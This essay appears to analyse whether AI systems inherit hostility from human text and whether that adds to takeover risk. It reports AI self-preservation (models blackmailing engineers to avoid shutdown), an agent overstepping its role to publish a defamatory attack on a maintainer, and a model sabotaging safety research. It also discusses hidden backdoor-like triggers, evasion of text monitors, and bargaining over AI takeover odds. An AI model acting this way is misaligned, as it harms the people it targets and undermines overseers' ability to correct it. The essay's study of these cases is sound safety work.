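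On either explanation, the malice must have come largely from pretraining, since neither the code nor the soup contained any. Emergent misalignment is therefore strong evidence that the assistant character can draw on hostile material in human text, but weaker evidence of inherited enmity in the ordinary sense, because nobody had provoked these models. Among the forms of spite that Macé and colleagues distinguish, the closest match is generalised spite, or group-specific spite for the Hitler character. Some of the bad advice, such as recommending theft to someone short of money, isn't spiteful at all, because a crook could give it without hating anybody.

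The researchers also set out to produce these results, unlike ordinary developers. Evans mentions a more realistic case at Anthropic, where a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began misbehaving in other ways. When asked to help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

### Stories about evil machines

Human text also contains scripts about AI itself, in which a machine learns that its makers plan to switch it off and turns against them. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models from across the industry sometimes behaved much like this, blackmailing engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026).

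In a statement that appears in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the threats originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. It added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company's researchers thought the model had most likely learned the behaviour from science fiction.

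Omohundro's chess robot would also blackmail an engineer to avoid being unplugged, even though it has learned nothing from human stories. We would therefore expect blackmail in a test whether a model had inherited human patterns of enmity or was reasoning instrumentally. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change the stories in the training data and see whether the behaviour changes.

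In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained small language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AI notably increased misaligned behaviour. Extra documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

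The experiment broadly supports Anthropic's account, though the models are tiny by current standards and the score measures misalignment in general, not just hostility. It also suggests that any enmity models inherit may not be specifically human, because Tice and colleagues changed what the models read about AI. An assistant taught in post-training to call itself an AI may be influenced more by stories about AIs than by stories about human feuds, but the experiment didn't compare the two.

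In the blackmail cases, an AI that threatens an engineer to keep itself running is an instrumental aggressor and need not be angry. If it learned this behaviour from fiction, then human text can pass on instrumental as well as reactive aggression. The source of an AI's hostility therefore does not determine which kind it is.

### Bing's quarrels in 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft began letting people try a chatbot built into its search engine, Bing. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects transcripts from the first days. In the best known, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot said the film wasn't out yet, and then that the year was still 2022. When the user pointed to the date on their phone, it suggested the phone might have a virus. It soon called the user unreasonable and stubborn.

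The user said they had meant well the whole time. The chatbot answered that the user had shown it only bad intention and had tried to deceive, confuse and annoy it. It then gave the user three options: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The search page had buttons for the first two.

This exchange fits the pattern of reactive aggression quite closely. The trigger is a contradiction, and the chatbot's words clearly show hostile attribution bias. Sell and colleagues would expect the demand for an apology from anger rather than hatred. But the harm was limited to some rude remarks and a threat to end the chat, so it is hard to call this aggression.

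In another exchange, Marvin von Hagen, a student who had got the chatbot to print its confidential rules, asked for its honest opinion of him and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web, found that he had posted about the rules, and called him a potential threat. It answered that protecting its rules mattered more and added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

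That sounds like retaliation used as a deterrent. But von Hagen's question had already mentioned harm, and the rest of the chatbot's sentence is a jumbled version of the rules he had leaked. Those rules required it to answer harmful requests with a disclaimer, a harmless summary or a similar but harmless task. The line may therefore come as much from those instructions as from any script about revenge. The rules are a less likely source of its accusation that he had hacked it, or of its warning that it would report him to the authorities if he tried again.

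WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reports that the Bing chatbot first complained about news coverage of its errors, then called Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien ugly, short and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. O'Brien's *Is Bing too belligerent?* reports that a growing number of people said Bing had disparaged them too. Of all the Bing cases, the attack on O'Brien looks most like reactive aggression, because the insults could gain the chatbot nothing and seem to have been meant only to wound him.

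Some other well-known examples are weaker evidence because the user invited them. WHIO, an Ohio broadcaster, notes that the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose had urged the chatbot to explore its darkest desires before it told him to leave his wife. Tom's Hardware more or less invited the chatbot to list grievances by asking who had harmed it and what it wanted to do about that. The chatbot replied that it could sue them, or harm them in retaliation if they had harmed it first, though it preferred not to harm anyone unless necessary.

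Microsoft gave two explanations in *The new Bing & Edge*. Chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about what it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone in which people addressed it. The second explanation is compatible with inherited enmity, because a rude remark in human writing tends to draw a rude reply, and a model that has learned this will match its user's tone. But this explanation doesn't fit the *Avatar* quarrel very well, since the chatbot was much ruder than the user.

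Willison wondered whether Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of training the chatbot on human ratings of its answers, though he was guessing from the leaked rules. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on such ratings, and ChatGPT hadn't produced anything comparable since its release at the end of November.

### The agent and the maintainer

Bing's chatbot could write only in a chat window, but three years later an AI agent could publish on its own blog. In February 2026 the agent, under the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. Matplotlib requires any new code to involve a human who understands the change.

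The agent looked into Shambaugh's past contributions, searched for personal information about him, and published an article attacking him by name. It accused him of prejudice against AI and attributed his decision to insecurity and a wish to protect his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh's account, republished in AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the article also presented invented details as fact. In a second article, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, including that it should fight back. It later apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

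The rejection plainly set off the attack, but the attack's purpose is less clear. Shambaugh thinks the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code, which would make it instrumental aggression. The article ends with an appeal to judge code on its merits, which fits his view, but a good part of it dwells on his character, as an angry person's would. Both motives could have been at work. If the agent would have written the article even after another maintainer had accepted the change, it probably wasn't writing to get the code accepted.

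It is also unclear how far anyone prompted the attack. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened*, Shambaugh wrote that a person might have ordered the article or told the agent to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have taken the rejection as an attack on its identity and its aim of being helpful, and responded in the opinionated, resourceful way its personality file encouraged. He thought human instruction would hardly be reassuring, because the agent had still been willing to carry out the attack.

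The operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said that he had neither asked for the article nor read it before it appeared, and that his usual messages were along the lines of "Respond how you want." Shambaugh believes him. The operator also published the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right, not to let humans or AI bully it, and not to be an asshole.

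The file is a milder version of the prompt that Fu gave Alex. It prepares the agent to see a refusal as bullying, but doesn't tell it to retaliate or to assume the worst of people. The agent then picked the target, the accusations and the form of the attack, apparently by itself. That is some evidence for the fourth step, though it depends on the account of an anonymous man with an interest in avoiding blame. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and pointed out that humans had been behind a lot of the apparent AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. The episode would be hard to rerun because the operator switched between models from several companies.

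### Frustration without attack

Better-controlled evidence comes from experiments designed to frustrate models. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave nine models tasks such as number puzzles with no solution and repeatedly told them that their answers were wrong. They collected 4,000 responses from each model. Another model rated these from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration, where 10 meant an incoherent breakdown. A second rater came within one point of the first on 78% of the responses it checked.

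Google's Gemma and Gemini models stood out for their high scores. More than 70% of eight-turn conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model, reached a score of 5 or higher, and its average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. For every model from another developer, the share of conversations reaching 5 or higher was below 1%.

Repeated failure is a classic example of the frustration described in the 1939 frustration-aggression hypothesis, and Berkowitz would expect it to provoke urges both to fight and to flee. Gemma shows little aggression when it fails repeatedly. It apologises, calls its own performance abysmal and gives up. The researchers also had an automated interviewer try to upset several open models with dismissals and threats. Gemma expressed more fear, depression and frustration than the others, but it didn't express the most anger.

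Gemini 2.5 Flash also spiralled into self-criticism. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* reported similar behaviour from Gemini in 2025, which a Google employee attributed to an "infinite looping bug". At least once, though, Gemini Flash turned on the user, saying it would no longer respond to messages that were just "Wrong" or "Incorrect". Soligo and colleagues regard such refusals as an early sign that negative emotion could drive coherent behaviour in more capable models.

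They also compared models before and after post-training to find where the distress came from. They took frustrated responses by Gemma, cut them off partway, and had another model reword them so that Gemma's style wouldn't influence the result. They then had different models continue each text 50 times. The pretrained versions of Gemma and two other open models, Qwen and OLMo, behaved in broadly similar ways. Post-training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen and OLMo. When the text was cut before any emotion had appeared, 6% of post-trained Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2% for pretrained Gemma and none for post-trained Qwen and OLMo.

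Human text therefore seems to have given all three models a similar, fairly weak tendency towards distress, which post-training then strengthened or suppressed. The researchers had no access to the details of Gemma's post-training, so they couldn't tell which part of it was responsible. The trait isn't permanent in the Gemma family. *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* found that Gemma 4 stayed much closer to its neutral state than Gemma 3 did under the same kind of rejection.

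### Sorting the cases

Identifying an AI's goal takes many runs under varied circumstances. There is only one episode each for Bing and MJ Rathbun, so the third column is partly guesswork.

| Case | Trigger | Apparent end | Nearest kind | Did anyone invite it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing and the film date | A contradiction | An apology | Reactive, very mild | No |
| Bing and von Hagen | His leak of its rules | No more tampering | Retaliatory threat, possibly as a deterrent | In part, since he asked about harm |
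| Bing and O'Brien | News coverage of its errors | His humiliation | Reactive | Apparently not |
| MJ Rathbun | Rejection of its code | Acceptance of the code, damage to Shambaugh, or both | Mixed | In part, through the personality file |
| Blackmail in Anthropic's tests | A planned shutdown | Continued operation | Instrumental | Researchers designed the dilemma |
| Models trained on insecure code | None needed | Unclear | General malice | Researchers trained it in |
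| Gemma under rejection | Repeated failure | An end to the task | Not aggression | Researchers provoked distress, not hostility |

The best examples of reactive hostility are thus two conversations with a chatbot from 2023 and, less certainly, one article from 2026. They show that such hostility can occur but not how often, and people share a transcript in which a search engine compares a reporter to Stalin far more readily than one of a routine search.

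### Roles, restraint and training

Sceptics can accept all of these cases and still deny that the models are hostile. In one transcript that Willison collected, Bing's chatbot laments its lost memories. He insists that it was just predicting the next words after absorbing too much bad science fiction, not having an existential crisis. On this view, the insults were also part of a role, and playing a role isn't the same as having a hostile disposition.

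The objection works well against anyone who thinks the chatbot was really hurt, but it does less to show that people are safe from the chatbot. Shambaugh answers that it makes no difference whether a man who breaks into your house is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. If ordinary events reliably trigger a role, and the model acts it out with real tools, the role works as a disposition for as long as it lasts. Evans goes further and guesses that most sophisticated behaviour in today's models comes from such characters, with no very different agent underneath.

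How long hostility lasts may matter more than whether it is a role. Starting a new conversation ended Bing's quarrel over the date, whereas the violinist's grudge against her colleague would last overnight. But a grievance can be stored outside the model. Bing's chatbot learned of von Hagen's leak from a web search. According to MJ Rathbun's personality file, the agent woke up fresh each session and its files were its memory. An agent that saved a note about who had wronged it could resume the quarrel the next morning, though Rathbun's apology suggests that it didn't keep this grievance for long.

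Another objection is that human text also teaches restraint. Most programmers who have a change rejected grumble a bit and move on, and people have written a lot about apologising, backing down and letting things go. The evidence supports this. The same DeepSeek model that played Alex also played David, whose retaliation score was close to zero. Soligo and colleagues cut off answers to ordinary text questions just as the first emotional words appeared, then had pretrained models continue them. Even with that start, only 5% to 14% of continuations reached high frustration. Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AI helped a lot. Byrnes even credits imitation of people for keeping current language models from being ruthless.

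So hostility doesn't appear to be a model's default. Rare hostility could still matter because so many people use these systems. Evans points out that a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously bad behaviour would affect a lot of people if a billion were using ChatGPT every month. If each of them ran that risk once, about a million people would be affected.

The most serious objection is that post-training can change the character that pretraining makes available. Post-training made Qwen and OLMo calmer, and if developers can reduce anger in the same way, inherited enmity might matter little beyond early chatbots. But it made Gemma less calm, so the direction of the effect depends on what developers do, and they may not notice it until users post transcripts.

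A hostile character can also survive good training and appear only under certain conditions. Evans's team trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the fish and seafood dishes, which contained something poisonous. When asked how to make money quickly, the resulting model suggested freelancing, but when the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. The normal recipes had confined the malicious character to conversations about the sea rather than removing it. An insult or a betrayal might work as a cue in the same way, and would be a far more natural one than fish because human text links both to hostility.

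## Whether hostility adds danger to goal-driven harm

Even if an insult can bring out a hostile character in an AI system, that hostility may add little to the danger people already face, because a capable system with the wrong goals could kill them without being hostile. Hostility adds to the danger only if it causes harm that the system's goals alone would not have caused, or worsens harm that they would have caused.

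### Reasons to think it adds little

War between people and AI systems wouldn't require hatred on either side. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, using a model political scientists apply to human wars. Fighting would destroy some of what is at stake, as with the two agents dividing grain, so both sides usually do better by agreeing on a split.

War can still break out if the sides disagree about who would win. If war would destroy 20% of the resources and each side puts its own chance of winning at 70%, each expects fighting to yield 56% of the original resources, and no split can give both of them that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought this kind of war before. War could also break out because the sides can't trust each other. People might expect an AI that accepts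 half the resources today to demand more once it is stronger, so they might attack while they still have a chance of winning. The AI might anticipate this and attack first. Goldstein assumes that both sides are broadly rational, so the model shows that war can start without hostility, but not that hostility would make no difference.

Anger might make an AI less dangerous, since it can make people worse at strategy. In *Anger impairs strategic behavior* (Castagnetti, Proto and Sofianos, 2023), university students played a game in groups of three. Each player picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to 70% of the group's average won £10, so it helped to anticipate what the others would pick. Beforehand, some students spent ten minutes writing about things that had made them angry, while others wrote about their day and their usual evenings. The angry students' choices were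 further from the best available number, and the estimated share who chose at random was nine percentage points higher. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* (Castagnetti and Proto, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the angry students earned about 20% less. In a second experiment, sadness had no comparable effect on the choices.

An AI that lost its temper might botch an attack that needed months of preparation. But Uri Gneezy and Alex Imas found in *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions* (2014) that anger made people more effective in some contests and less effective in others.

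Anger may not impair language models' planning at all. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, had several small models imagine an infuriating scene and then play a card game for 100 rounds. Two of the four decks paid $100 a draw but lost money in the long run because of heavy penalties, while the other two paid $50 and came out ahead. On average, anger made no significant difference to how well the models learned to avoid the losing decks. It did have an effect in particular set-ups, but not always in the same direction. One Qwen model settled on a deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry, while a larger model, GPT-oss-20b, settled later. An imagined scene is a weak substitute for a real provocation, but these results give people no reason to rely on anger to make an AI plan badly.

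A reactively aggressive system would at least be likely to reveal its hostility. Bing's chatbot was quarrelling with users within days of its release, when it could do little more than insult them, and Microsoft had time to respond. The machine Bostrom describes, which cooperates until it can win, would give no such warning. But a warning helps only if developers then remove the hostility. If they only train the system to stay polite, it will still be dangerous but will no longer show it.

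### Harm that goals alone would not cause

The instrumental argument hardly applies to an AI agent whose only goal is to finish tonight's backup and then stop. But if an administrator's abuse set off an enmity script, the agent might wipe the backups. Hostility could therefore make a system with modest goals dangerous, and developers might have given that system wide access because its goals were modest.

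Hostility can also persist when the harm no longer brings any benefit, and some evidence suggests that language models, like people, will punish others at a loss to themselves. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), four models watched one player divide 30 points with another. Each model could then give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. The models punished more often than 1,017 people in the same position and were less deterred by losing points. They punished much more as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14. Asking them to report their emotions first made them punish more, as it did people.

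This is weaker evidence of vengefulness than it looks. The divider hadn't wronged the model, so the punishment resembles moral indignation more than revenge. A model also has no use for its points, which may be why it gives them up so easily. The number of points needed to punish had more effect on the two reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem before answering, than on the other two.

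In other games, models show little sign of lasting grudges. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had Qwen models contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. People usually contribute less as such a game goes on, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes one test of one agent, in which the experimenters made an opponent betray the agent after it had been cooperating. The agent retaliated at once, slightly more harshly than profit alone would justify. When the opponent backed down in the next round, the agent immediately resumed cooperating.

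### How a grudge can defeat a bargain

Spite can rule out every division of the grain between two trading agents, and it can also spoil attempts to buy an AI's cooperation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with the wrong goals and a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If the AI values every extra unit of resources equally, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying. Forethought, a research organisation, therefore recommends training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. In its main example, the AI's utility from a wealth of *w* dollars is

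u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This is 0 for an AI with nothing and approaches 1 as wealth grows without limit. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 50% chance of succeeding if it rebels and a 51% chance of being paid by people if it cooperates. An offer of $394, or about ten cents a day, is then enough.

Now suppose the AI also has a grudge, and values an attempt to hurt people at *g*, on the same scale, even if the attempt fails. Let *p* be its chance of a successful rebellion and *q* the chance it gives to getting paid. It accepts an offer of *x* dollars only if

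q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p + g

| Value of hurting people (*g*) | Smallest offer that works if *q* is 51% | Smallest offer that works if *q* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $394 | $82 |
| 0.005 | $463 | $83 |
| 0.01 | None | $84 |
| 0.2 | None | $151 |
| 0.4 | None | None |

If the AI only half trusts people, a grudge that matters to it a hundredth as much as limitless wealth is enough to make it refuse any sum. In general, no payment works once *g* reaches *q* − *p*. Payment can outweigh a larger grudge if the AI trusts people more, but its limited interest in money, which made it cheap to satisfy, also limits how large that grudge can be.

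However, hostility can only prevent a deal that was possible in the first place. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* notes that powerful AIs with large ambitions may ignore any offer short of a huge one and try to take over instead. Goldstein likewise restricts his model to AIs of roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger side has little to fear from fighting. So hostility probably matters most in AIs that are strong enough to do serious harm but weak enough to prefer a deal.

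There may also be several powerful AIs, some of them on people's side. Macé and colleagues worry that spite could keep well-intentioned AIs from forming the alliances they would need to deter dangerous ones.

### Many copies, and what happens after a victory

Developers often run thousands of copies of one model, and whatever provokes one copy may provoke the rest. Suppose 1,000 copies run the computers of a hospital network, and each has a 1% chance of turning hostile when it learns that the network plans to replace it. If the chances are independent, about ten copies turn hostile and the staff can probably stop them. But if the 1% is the chance that this news provokes the model itself, there is a 99% chance that no copies turn hostile and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. Both cases average ten hostile copies, but a disaster is much more likely in the second.

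Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling in which a mob of twenty fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members can't coordinate. A common trigger for hostility could coordinate copies of an AI without any communication. Copies with a shared long-term goal might coordinate this way even without hostility, so hostility adds the most danger where each copy cares only about its own task.

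Hostility could also make defeat worse. An AI that had won control and didn't care about people might let them starve, but it would have no reason to torment them. Macé and colleagues are concerned that a spiteful AI might create suffering because it valued suffering for its own sake. A vengeful AI might keep people alive to punish them.

Some hostile AIs would do less harm than an indifferent one. An AI with a grievance against one engineer may have none against the engineer's neighbours, and it may stop once it feels avenged. An indifferent AI that covers the world's farmland with solar panels has no similar reason to stop.

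### Hostile ends and patient plans

A woman who spends six years arranging her former partner's ruin is hostile but not impulsive. An AI with this kind of hostility would want to harm people and would pursue that aim calmly, so neither of the two reassurances about anger would apply to it. Its planning needn't suffer, because it wouldn't be agitated. Castagnetti and colleagues tested students who had just spent ten minutes dwelling on what made them angry, which is very different from acting on a settled hatred. The AI also wouldn't give itself away with outbursts, because it could see that they would ruin its plan.

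Macé and colleagues describe how training might produce such a system. Early in training, an AI may pick up a rough motive, such as harming others in certain circumstances. Later, its motives might settle into a coherent goal around the time it learns how training works. It would then have a reason to behave well until release, to keep training from changing that goal. They present this as one possibility among several, and there is no known case of it happening with spite.

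Sceptics could fairly define a wish to harm people as another unsafe goal, which would make hostility a form of goal-driven harm. Hostility could still add danger. Surrender or trade might protect people from an AI that merely found them in its way, but an AI that wanted people to suffer would be harder to bargain with, because it would want the harm itself. It would also have a reason to seek out even a remote village with nothing worth taking.

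### How much the two dangers overlap

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI's goals lead to catastrophe and a 4% chance that hostility does. Adding these gives 14%, but that counts some futures twice if either cause would have been enough by itself. The correct total is

P(goals or hostility) = P(goals) + P(hostility) − P(both)

| How the causes are related | Chance of both | Total risk | Points saved by removing hostility | Points saved by removing unsafe goals |
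|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility strikes only where goals would have anyway | 4% | 10% | 0 | 6 |
| Three points overlap | 3% | 11% | 1 | 7 |
| They are independent | 0.4% | 13.6% | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| They never coincide | 0% | 14% | 4 | 10 |

A 4% risk of hostile catastrophe can therefore add anywhere from zero to four percentage points to the total risk, depending on how much it overlaps with the risk from unsafe goals. A small risk can add more than a large one. For example, a 2% risk confined to AIs with otherwise safe goals adds two points, while an 8% risk adds only half a point if 7.5 points of it overlap with the risk from unsafe goals.

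Nobody has measured the overlap between hostile AIs and AIs with unsafe goals, and it could be large or small. Careless developers would probably produce AIs with both problems, which would make it large. But if Byrnes is right that imitating people and pursuing results are separate ways to build a capable AI, hostility learned from people might appear mostly in AIs that imitate, and ruthlessness mostly in AIs that pursue results. The overlap would then be small.

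The formula also leaves out catastrophes that need both causes. In the steelworks AI's starting case (100 for cooperating, 150 for a successful attack, 0 for a failed one), a 60% chance of success makes attacking worth 90, so the AI cooperates. If it also has a grudge that makes attacking the owners worth an extra 15, the total is 105 and it attacks. If a successful attack brought in no extra steel, attacking would be worth only 75 even with the grudge, and the AI would cooperate. These catastrophes are in neither the 10% nor the 4%, so the true total could be above 14%.

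All these percentages are invented. Real forecasts may not be much firmer, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that forecasters are only reporting a gut feeling. The invented percentages also count every catastrophe as equally bad, which understates how much hostility matters if it leads to cruelty.

### What each danger means for how people treat AI

Treating an AI courteously won't help if the danger comes from its goals. Omohundro's chess robot would disable a polite engineer as readily as a rude one. Developers would have to change the AI's goals or make attacking people a poor way to achieve them. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, so that neither side misjudges its chances in a war, and limiting how fast those capabilities grow. He also favours trade, supported by property and contract rights for AIs, because both sides would lose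 the benefits of trade if they fought.

If hostility is the problem, how people treat AI systems matters more. People could let a model abandon a hopeless task or leave an abusive conversation, and they could avoid personality files that prime an agent to see bullying everywhere. Goldstein warns that if people persistently treat AIs as low in status and unworthy of moral concern, negotiations with them are more likely to resemble some of the worst ethnic conflicts. Even without feeling humiliated, a model trained on accounts of revolts by mistreated groups might imitate them if its own situation looked similar enough. The hostility could also start with people. Goldstein thinks politicians might blame AIs for lost jobs and start a conflict as a diversion.

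Removing provocations would not be enough. A system with a billion users is bound to meet some abuse, and a closed request was enough to provoke MJ Rathbun. Developers would also need to make their models harder to provoke. Using several quite different models might keep one trigger from affecting all of them at once. Goldstein also recommends a variety of designs, because it would make it harder for AIs to coordinate.

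Fair terms could reduce both dangers. Promising the steelworks AI a second plant gives it more to lose by attacking and may also prevent a grievance from forming. But no terms would satisfy an AI that was spiteful without a grievance. Such offers wouldn't prevent by-product harm either, unless people made them conditional on avoiding that harm.

### Whether conciliation rewards threats

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what deals with AI systems would look like and whether the idea is worth considering. One objection is that making concessions to dangerous AIs will encourage them to be dangerous.

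If an AI's share in a deal with humans depends on its chance of taking over, it gains by being more dangerous, or by seeming so. *Agenda* favours trading with partly misaligned AIs, but its examples show this problem. In one imagined exchange, an AI offers not to attempt a takeover in return for an 80/20 split. The developers then reveal defences that cut its real chance of success to about 5%, and the split changes to match. A much stronger AI, 99.9% sure of winning, asks for 99.9% of the reachable universe. If angry outbursts also won concessions, training could favour bad-tempered AIs, just as it can favour spiteful bargainers.

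People can avoid much of this by offering fair terms before anyone makes a threat, and by making those terms depend on good conduct. Under Forethought's basic deal, AIs receive a wage as long as they follow instructions and nobody catches them doing anything suspicious. An AI that made threats would lose its wage instead of getting a rise. It should still have a way to return to cooperation, because an AI that expects to be scrapped whatever it does has less reason to hold back. This approach works less well for an AI so powerful that people couldn't safely refuse its demands.

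Forethought also considers the worry that AIs would spend their wages on a rebellion, and offers the analogy of a dictator who gives his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly adds to their power, but it might make them less inclined to stage a coup.

Macé and colleagues note that making AIs less spiteful could lead rivals to offer them worse deals, because the rivals wouldn't expect them to hit back. They think this effect would be fairly small, partly because rivals often won't know how spiteful an AI is.

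According to *notes on cooperating with unaligned ais*, AI companies can't come close to guaranteeing how anyone will treat their models in the long term, so promises about it might damage the credibility of human promises in general. If a promise were broken, an AI with unsafe goals but no hostility would give less weight to the next offer, while an AI that had learned enmity scripts might treat it as a betrayal. It would therefore be safer for companies to make and keep small promises that they can afford, such as ten cents a day.

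## Whether reactive hostility is easier to detect

Developers can't settle an AI's grievance or remove a provocation unless they notice the hostility. Reactive hostility ought to be easier to notice than instrumental aggression because psychologists know its usual triggers, it tends to show in what the aggressor says, and testers can provoke it on purpose.

An automated tester can check for reactive hostility by insulting a model, rejecting its work or threatening to replace it thousands of times in an afternoon. Testing for instrumental aggression takes more ingenuity, because the tester has to create a situation in which hurting someone would help the model reach its goal. A capable model might recognize the test, or hold back because it expects a better chance later. It could also stay calm. In Fu's simulated school, Bailey's anger scores matched those of the harmless David, so a monitor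 that looked for anger would have missed Bailey.

### Provoking models on purpose

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, provoked eight models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each conversation began with a harmless request, such as help with code. Over five turns the user then moved from frustration to insults to sustained personal abuse. The researchers looked for replies in which the model said it would not continue and offered no way to resume. They found none in the first three turns, so a tester who stopped after the first insult would have missed this behavior. It appeared in 4 of the 384 replies at the fourth turn and 62 of the 384 at the fifth. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half its conversations this way, and four models never did.

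Ending a conversation isn't aggression, though, and the researchers had no category for retaliation, so we can't tell from their figures whether any model insulted the user back. Some of the replies are also hard to interpret. Claude Fable 5 said in all 48 of its final replies that it was still available, but it did visible work on the task in only 7, which may be a sensible way to set a limit but could also be sulking if a human colleague did it.

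### Rare triggers

Suppose a model turns hostile in one provoked conversation in 10,000. If *p* is that probability and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no hostility in *n* tests is

P(none) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Testers would therefore need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Automated testers can run that many, but they also need to know what might provoke the model. The model that Evans's team trained on poisonous seafood recipes could pass any number of tests made up of insults. A real trigger might be just as hard to guess. For example, an agent might show no hostility through a day of abuse and turn hostile only when a colleague took credit for a program it had written the week before.

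Reading the training data may not reveal the trigger either. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small datasets that look like ordinary training material but teach a model something unwanted, such as resisting shutdown. The search found 6,575 of them across eight kinds of behaviour. Machine-learning researchers examined 64 of the datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly predicted a behaviour the data would cause, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model got 86%, so developers may do better to have a model read the data. The search favoured datasets with surprising effects, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict.

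### Hostility that stays out of the text

Training can teach a model not to sound angry without removing whatever made it angry. Soligo and colleagues worry that a capable model could hide its anger at a user and then act on it unpredictably. They found that training Gemma to be calm reduced internal signs of distress as well as distressed language, but they expect hidden emotion to become more of a concern as models improve.

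Some evidence suggests that a concept can still be detected when a model suppresses it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models were prompted to avoid a concept. The models mostly stopped mentioning it, but researchers could still recover it from the activations, and the output stayed closer to it in meaning than when the prompt didn't mention it. If anger works the same way, a model instructed to stay polite might still show signs of anger. Training a model to suppress anger might leave fewer traces than prompting it to, however, because a prompt has to name what it forbids.

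Other experiments suggest that transcripts can miss states that affect a model's behaviour. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about two meaningless places with names like "Zone K7". They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering its activations towards a pleasant or an unpleasant state only during the passages about one zone. Next, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The text was identical in every condition, and only the intermediate results that the model stored while reading it differed. Even so, five of the seven models clearly tended to favour a zone with pleasant steering and avoid one with unpleasant steering.

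No monitor could have predicted those shifts from the text. But Berg and Kaiser created the states themselves, and it is not yet known whether a real insult produces similar ones. Choosing between two imaginary zones is also very different from attacking someone.

Hostile language may be a poor guide to hostile acts. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) placed 25 agents, all run by the language model Mistral Small 24B, in a virtual town for three simulated days. The researchers divided the agents into two groups and repeatedly told them whether the other group threatened their safety and resources, their values and traditions, both or neither. Both kinds of threat led to more hateful language. But hateful language in one hour didn't predict more hostile acts in the next, whereas a stronger preference for the agent's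 own group did. A filter for hateful words would have detected the agents' response to threats, but it wouldn't have helped to predict their hostile acts.

### A direction for hostility

Abdurahman and colleagues also looked for hostility inside the model. They wrote 40 short encounters with a member of the other group, in places such as a café or a park. For 20 of these, they told the model to give either a hostile or a calm response, and discarded responses that didn't fit the instruction. They derived a hostility direction from the remaining responses. They then steered the model along it in the other 20 encounters, without asking for hostility, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5.

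| Steering | Average hostility rating |
|---|---|
| Away from hostility | 1.40 |
| None | 1.63 |
| Towards hostility | 4.44 |

The direction clearly affects behaviour. Statements about being threatened, a provocation of sorts, also moved the model's activations towards it. A detector of reactive hostility would need to pick up roughly this kind of shift.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The statements told agents that they strongly felt threatened, which comes close to telling them how to react. The researchers also built the direction from hostility they had asked for, including intimidation, which an agent can use without anger, so the direction may fail to separate an angry agent from a calculating one. They chose a Mistral model because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 suppressed hostility or refused to produce it, so the direction may also be harder to find in models with stricter training.

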